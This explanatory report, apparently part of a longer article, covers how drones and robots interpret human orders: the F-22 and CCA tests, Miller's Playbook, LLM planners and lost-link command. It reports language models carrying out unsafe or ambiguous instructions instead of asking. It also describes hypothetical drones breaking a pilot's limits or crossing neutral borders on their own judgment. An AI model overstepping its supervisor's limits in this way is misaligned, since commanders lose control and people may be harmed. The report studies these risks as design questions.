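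Some errors came from ambiguous commands rather than faulty speech recognition. The system could interpret "stop what you are doing" as "suspend", which makes a drone hover, or as "abort", which ends the mission and makes it land or return. Ameri and colleagues' design requires confirmation for critical commands such as "abort", however confident the software is. This protects against an unwanted abort, but if the operator wanted to abort and the software chose "suspend", the drone could stay in the air.

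Another objection is that language models often act when they should ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. The best model held back on 39% of them. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models usually picked one and held back only 2.6% of the time on average. Giving a model more time to reason made it less cautious.

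Telling the models explicitly that they could decline or ask raised the rate from 15% to 88% for one model and from 18% to 91% for another. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on how the models are prompted, and newer models may behave differently. But the test included no orders that the robot should have carried out, so it could not show whether the cautious models would also have questioned clear orders, as CATWAY did.

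Finally, operators may approve plans without checking them. In the OPS-USERS experiment, three people approved attacks that their orders forbade. LLM-CRF's operators did much better, but they had only three drones and knew the mission well. Sautenkov and colleagues think the first question for a user study is whether operators catch errors in a proposed plan. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that tests also measure the burden of approving plans. Until such studies exist, counting an approval button as a safeguard is risky, particularly for long plans that arrive often.

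Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the prize competition, OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targeting. This limits the damage a model can do directly, but a wrong translation can still send every drone to do the wrong job.

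### Orders that change during the mission

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the competition's software must adapt its plans to new information without stopping to ask the commander, because jamming or terrain may block the link after an order is given. A plan written once at the start works poorly when conditions change. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone planner that checks each plan against altitude limits and a boundary, but has trouble if a target moves between planning and execution.

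When a new order does get through, the software must fit it into a mission already under way. In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested this with household robots in October 2026. Their software can combine a new instruction with the current task, queue it, interrupt the task or ask for clarification. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing. A robot already going to the kitchen can fetch a cup on the same trip, but one working in the garage can get it later.

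In 120 written scenarios, CIRRA chose the right response 74.2% of the time, against 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the whole plan. The rewriting methods often dropped or reordered tasks that the user still wanted, in as many as 84 scenarios. CIRRA avoids this by keeping the existing tasks in order and only inserting new ones. One rival method checked its plans with a simulator and made no such mistakes, but it failed to combine two tasks every time it should have. Its plans, like the CommandSwarm tree that signals success too early, were valid but wrong.

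New orders can also contradict old ones. Suppose a commander tells a drone to stay over a truck and never to cross the northern ridge. If the truck drives over the ridge, the drone can't obey both orders. Yeke and colleagues included contradictory instructions in their test, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". One common error was to ignore the conflict and write an ordinary plan, which for the drone could mean following the truck across the ridge. Software that stored the ridge as a hard constraint would keep the drone on its side, and could then report that the drone had lost the truck.

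CIRRA preserves existing tasks, which would help with a standing ban but makes orders harder to withdraw, because none of its four responses cancels an earlier task. If a commander says the truck now matters more than the rest of the valley, a drone using the same method could stop searching to follow the truck, then go back to searching an area the commander no longer cares about.

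## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft by stated orders

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave orders in flight to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by the American company Anduril. The YFQ-44A is one of the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. The Air Force says the drone carried out the pilot's stated orders, and its description does not mention any software that estimates what the pilot wants.

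### What the pilot ordered and what the drone decided

An F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone, according to an Air Force statement quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The drone then flew manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside these drones during the summer but had not controlled them.

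Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, adds that the drone's onboard software interpreted the directives and executed them in real time. "Interpreted" might mean turning "patrol here" into a flight path, or working out which of several targets the pilot had in mind. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Air Force has described the orders only in general terms. It has not published a list of the directives, the limits a pilot can attach to them, or what the drone does with an order it cannot carry out.

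Earlier flights with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, give a better idea of such orders. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled one from a tablet in the cockpit, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a tablet that works through a computing module, which makes it easier to add new software to the F-22. The F-22's maker, Lockheed Martin (2025), also reported that a pilot flying from Nellis Air Force Base had used an open cockpit interface to send "control directions" to a drone. The pilot in the 2026 test probably used a tablet too.

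In a further test in February 2026, the orders covered coordinated manoeuvres, flying to waypoints, patrolling and engaging an airborne threat, according to BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming*. An order to fly to a waypoint leaves the drone to choose little more than its speed and height, while an order to engage a threat also leaves it to choose how to approach. The president of General Atomics' aircraft division said the software carried out the pilot's commands and also used the drone's own sensors to make "independent decisions". Military Times (2026) describes the aim as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority.

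How a drone fills in the details of an order depends on its software, which the Air Force buys separately from the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base has described a common architecture into which Shield AI was integrating its software on the YFQ-44 and Collins was integrating its own on General Atomics' YFQ-42. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy systems by February 2026. Being able to change the software helps the Air Force avoid depending on one supplier. But a pilot who has learned how one program flies a patrol may find that another flies it differently, even on the same aircraft with the same order.

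In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the drones in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Drones in formation have to keep adjusting to one another, and no pilot could order each adjustment separately. By December, four of the drones were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. The formation flights are evidence that the drones can coordinate with each other, but the Air Force is worried about the harder question of whether a pilot can direct a whole formation in combat.

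### Too much data for one pilot

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the Air Force's acquisition office told a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it is still unclear how many drones one pilot will direct. Past proposals range from three to eight.

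Giving orders to that many drones takes time. If each drone needed a new order every two minutes, and each order took 12 seconds of the pilot's attention, three drones would take up 30% of the pilot's time and eight would take up 80%. The F-22 has one seat, so the same person also has to fly the fighter. A single order to all eight drones would reduce that to 10%, provided they could divide the work among themselves.

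Cropsey was talking mainly about information flowing to the pilot. He expects software to collect data from many sensors, interpret it and present it to the person responsible for lethal decisions. He compared the goal to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. Better ways of giving orders would not achieve this alone, because the software also has to select what the pilot needs to see.

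The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used its Crew Intent Estimator to infer what the helicopter crew was doing, and selected information partly on that basis. A stated order can also guide this selection. If a pilot has told a drone to patrol for 40 minutes, the software can stay silent while the patrol goes as planned. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, compares this to an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. The anaesthetist reviews their plans, hears occasional updates, and otherwise wants to be interrupted only when something departs significantly from the plan.

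### Playbook

Christopher Miller worked on both approaches. In 1999, he and Hannen published the results of the helicopter trials, and he and two other colleagues proposed "tasking interfaces" for directing uncrewed combat aircraft. That work led to Playbook, which lets a supervisor direct vehicles by calling named plays.

A play combines a goal with a range of acceptable methods. Miller's example is the Hail Mary in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name doesn't specify how many players run, where they go or who receives the ball, but it rules out carrying the ball forward, even if that would gain as much ground. The captain can call the play and leave the rest to the team, tell particular players where to run, or use the play as a starting point for a new one.

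In an invented play called "screen", a drone flies ahead of the fighter and looks for enemy aircraft. The software stores the play as a hierarchy of tasks. Screening consists of reaching a position, searching from there, reporting any aircraft and returning. Searching consists of choosing a flight pattern and sensors. A drone could also find enemy fighters by flying toward their airfield until they took off, but that isn't part of the play, so the software cannot choose it.

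The pilot selects a drone, calls "screen", touches a position on the map and asks for 45 minutes there. The pilot also forbids the drone to cross the coast or switch on its radar. The software chooses the height, speed and search pattern, and plans to use only sensors that do not transmit.

Before the drone sets off, the software checks its fuel. Suppose it has enough for 80 minutes, needs 15 minutes to fly each way and must keep 10 in reserve. The longest it can stay is:

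80 − 15 − 15 − 10 = 40 minutes

The software therefore reports that the drone can hold the position for 40 minutes but not 45. Miller recommends this kind of warning for any play that would run a drone down to its minimum fuel. The pilot accepts 40 minutes, and the drone leaves.

After 20 minutes on station, the pilot wants the drone farther forward and drags its position to a point 5 minutes away, which is 20 minutes from base. The drone has 45 minutes of fuel left, so its remaining time at the new position is:

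45 − 5 − 20 − 10 = 10 minutes

The software shows the pilot that the aircraft could have stayed another 20 minutes at the old position, and the pilot decides whether the move is worth it. The limits on the coast and the radar still apply, because the pilot changed only the position. In the OPS-USERS experiment, by contrast, operators changed their priorities with the same buttons that could make the planner propose a forbidden attack.

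The limits would also have to stay with the drone if someone else took over. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Marines and Navy want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during an operation. A new supervisor who saw only the drone's position might not realise that its radar was off for a reason.

Even a detailed call leaves most rules unstated. For example, a football captain never has to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls such shared rules and priorities the "backplane". Drones have a few such rules, such as returning to a set point if they lose their signal. Miller also wants them to flag any order that conflicts with the backplane. For instance, a commander may deliberately send a drone on a mission it will not survive, but the software should ask for confirmation first.

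### Results with four and eight robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opposing robots. Depending on the experiment, they could direct their robots with plays, manually set waypoints, or both.

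| Experiment | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Playbook against an opponent that might attack or defend | More successful missions, completed in less time |
| 2 | Using both plays and manual control | Better performance, with a small rise in perceived workload |
| 3 | Eight interfaces, some more restricted than others | Flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but not with eight |

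The third result was that participants with eight robots no longer benefited from being able to choose between levels of detail, or between directing one robot and directing several, though plays may still have worked. A likely reason is that they had no time to use those choices. This matters for the Air Force because its possible numbers of drones per pilot fall on both sides of the point where the benefit disappeared. A fighter pilot might run out of time with fewer drones because, unlike the participants, the pilot also has an aircraft to fly. But the drones of 2026 can do far more for themselves than simulated robots could in 2005.

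Designers write plays for situations they expect, so pilots will eventually face one that no play fits. Miller and his colleagues were concerned that people used to plays might then be complacent, rely on a poorly fitting play or be out of practice at working without one. The second experiment supports keeping manual control available, because people did better when they could switch between plays and manual control. But manual control is slowest when there are many vehicles, and a fighter pilot may not have time for it.

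The drone could also improvise. Miller describes a quarterback who cannot throw the Hail Mary and runs with the ball instead, which still gains ground but is no longer the play the captain called. If clouds hide everything from the screening drone's passive sensors, it could get the same result by switching on its radar, but that would reveal its position and break one of the pilot's limits. The drone should therefore report that it cannot screen under those conditions and let the pilot decide whether the screening or the limit matters more.

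### Should automation change without an order?

Playbook is adaptable automation, which changes its behavior when the supervisor tells it to. Adaptive automation changes its behavior on its own, based on an estimate of what the supervisor wants or can cope with. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), however, called its design an "adaptive delegation interface" even though the user controlled the adaptation. The company also noted that few experiments had studied how people supervise uncrewed vehicles.

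*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that adaptable automation can keep supervisors better informed, balance their workload, and help them use automation more accurately. Advocates of adaptive automation can reply that people most need help when they are too busy to ask for it, as when a pilot evading a missile cannot also tell three drones to spread out.

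Calling a play takes little time, and the small rise in workload in the second RoboFlag experiment suggests that it takes little effort. Changes that nobody ordered also take attention, because the supervisor has to notice and understand them. Pilots in Brand and Schulte's helicopter trials did not always understand which kind of help the assistant was giving.

Supervisors can also give some orders in advance. Miller includes priorities that depend on the situation among the things a supervisor can delegate. Before take-off, a pilot might tell the drones to scatter if an enemy radar locks on to the fighter. The drones can then react in a fraction of a second, and they only have to recognise the radar, not estimate what the pilot wants. This answers much of the argument about speed. It does not help when the pilot's intentions change, since no sensor detects that the pilot has decided the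 patrol no longer matters.

Adaptable automation should also be easier to predict, because it changes when the supervisor gives an order. On the approach to Orly in 1994, the A310's automation changed its own mode and the crew did not notice. But Miller accepts that in any moderately complex system, explicit instructions and the backplane will still combine in unexpected ways. If a drone turns away from its patrol, the pilot may not know whether it is low on fuel, avoiding a threat or following a default the pilot has forgotten.

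The strongest reason to require an order is that it helps establish who is responsible. Miller describes delegation as a contract in which a subordinate who acts within the instructions will not be blamed for the result. If a drone attacks because it wrongly estimated that the pilot wanted it to, the pilot has given no such instruction, and the pilot and the software's designers could each blame the other. With a stated order, investigators can at least compare what the drone did with what the pilot said.

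But a clear order can still be a bad one. Under Miller's contract, a subordinate has no duty to detect orders that are badly expressed or would do harm, though doing so may help. The three OPS-USERS operators who attacked too early gave the planner valid commands, so by this standard the planner did nothing wrong. For weapons, it would be better to require the subordinate to check each command against the current rules of engagement, which it could do without estimating the operator's wishes.

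As with the helicopter assistants, it seems better to choose between the two kinds of automation by how much harm a wrong estimate can do than to prefer one kind in general. Software could estimate which of eight drones the pilot is concerned about and enlarge that drone's video, which would help with the problem Cropsey describes. It should move a drone off its patrol or fire a weapon only on the pilot's order, which could be given in advance.

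### A drone that has lost contact

A drone cannot receive orders if jamming has cut its link to the pilot. Returning to a set point is a safe default, but an enemy with a jammer could then remove every drone from a battle. Hepworth and colleagues propose that a vehicle instead continue on its own within the commander's intent, under what they call meaningful human command.

They offer it as an alternative to meaningful human control, a widely discussed condition for using autonomous weapons. Definitions of that condition usually set four requirements. Operators must have enough training and information to make good decisions. They must be able to intervene, with enough time to do so. The system must be reliable and predictable, and someone must be accountable for it at every stage from design to disposal. A drone that has lost contact fails the second requirement because its operators can't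 intervene.

Under meaningful human command, people make the main decisions before the link fails, when the commander states the intent and its limits. The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the term in 2023 for a narrower idea, inspired by the directives patients write about their future medical care. Her version specifies the actions a system may take across a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues instead rely on the commander's intent, which is meant to guide a subordinate in scenarios nobody listed.

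Their own comparison of people and machines shows how difficult this is. Of the principles behind mission command, they list competence and accepting risk as suitable for machines, and mutual trust as unsuitable, because a drone cannot return a commander's confidence. They answer "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, the four principles a drone would depend on if it faced an unforeseen situation alone.

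Suppose a drone has to protect a tanker, an aircraft that refuels fighters in flight. The drone's orders are to patrol a line between the tanker and an enemy coast for 40 minutes, without firing or crossing the coast. Jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Ten minutes later, the tanker loses an engine and turns towards the nearest airfield, on a route through a neutral country's airspace. The orders do not mention that country, because nobody expected any aircraft to go near it.

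| What the drone has been given | What it does |
|---|---|
| A patrol line and a time | Keeps patrolling, although the tanker has gone |
| The same, plus the purpose of protecting the tanker | Follows the tanker into neutral airspace |
| The purpose, plus a ban on entering neutral airspace | Stops at the border or flies around it |
| An order to return if the link fails | Left for home before the engine failed |

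Stating the purpose keeps the drone from guarding empty sky, but it can also lead the drone to cross the border. A human wingman would know without being told that taking an armed aircraft into a neutral country is a serious matter, but for the drone, someone has to add that rule to the backplane. Designers can foresee this rule and make it a hard constraint on every mission, but they will not foresee every such rule. Miller's safeguard of asking the supervisor to confirm a doubtful order doesn't work without a link.

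If the drone did cross the border, Hepworth and colleagues would say that people remained responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system. That is true, but those people would include the commander who gave the orders, the designers who left out the rule and the officers who approved the drone for use. The principle does not determine how to divide the blame among them.

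Preference inference could fill part of the gap, but only if earlier routes had come near a border. If the commander had often sent drones the long way around neutral countries, software could have learned before the jamming that the commander considered the detour worth the extra time.

The drone could choose the action that is easiest to undo by staying outside the border and watching the tanker for as long as its sensors allow, but the tanker would then be unprotected for part of its journey. Hepworth and colleagues consider machines well suited to accepting risk because they can quantify it. The drone might be able to estimate the chance that enemy fighters will reach the tanker. To decide whether to follow, it would also need to weigh losing the tanker against violating neutral airspace, and the commander has to set the relative weights.
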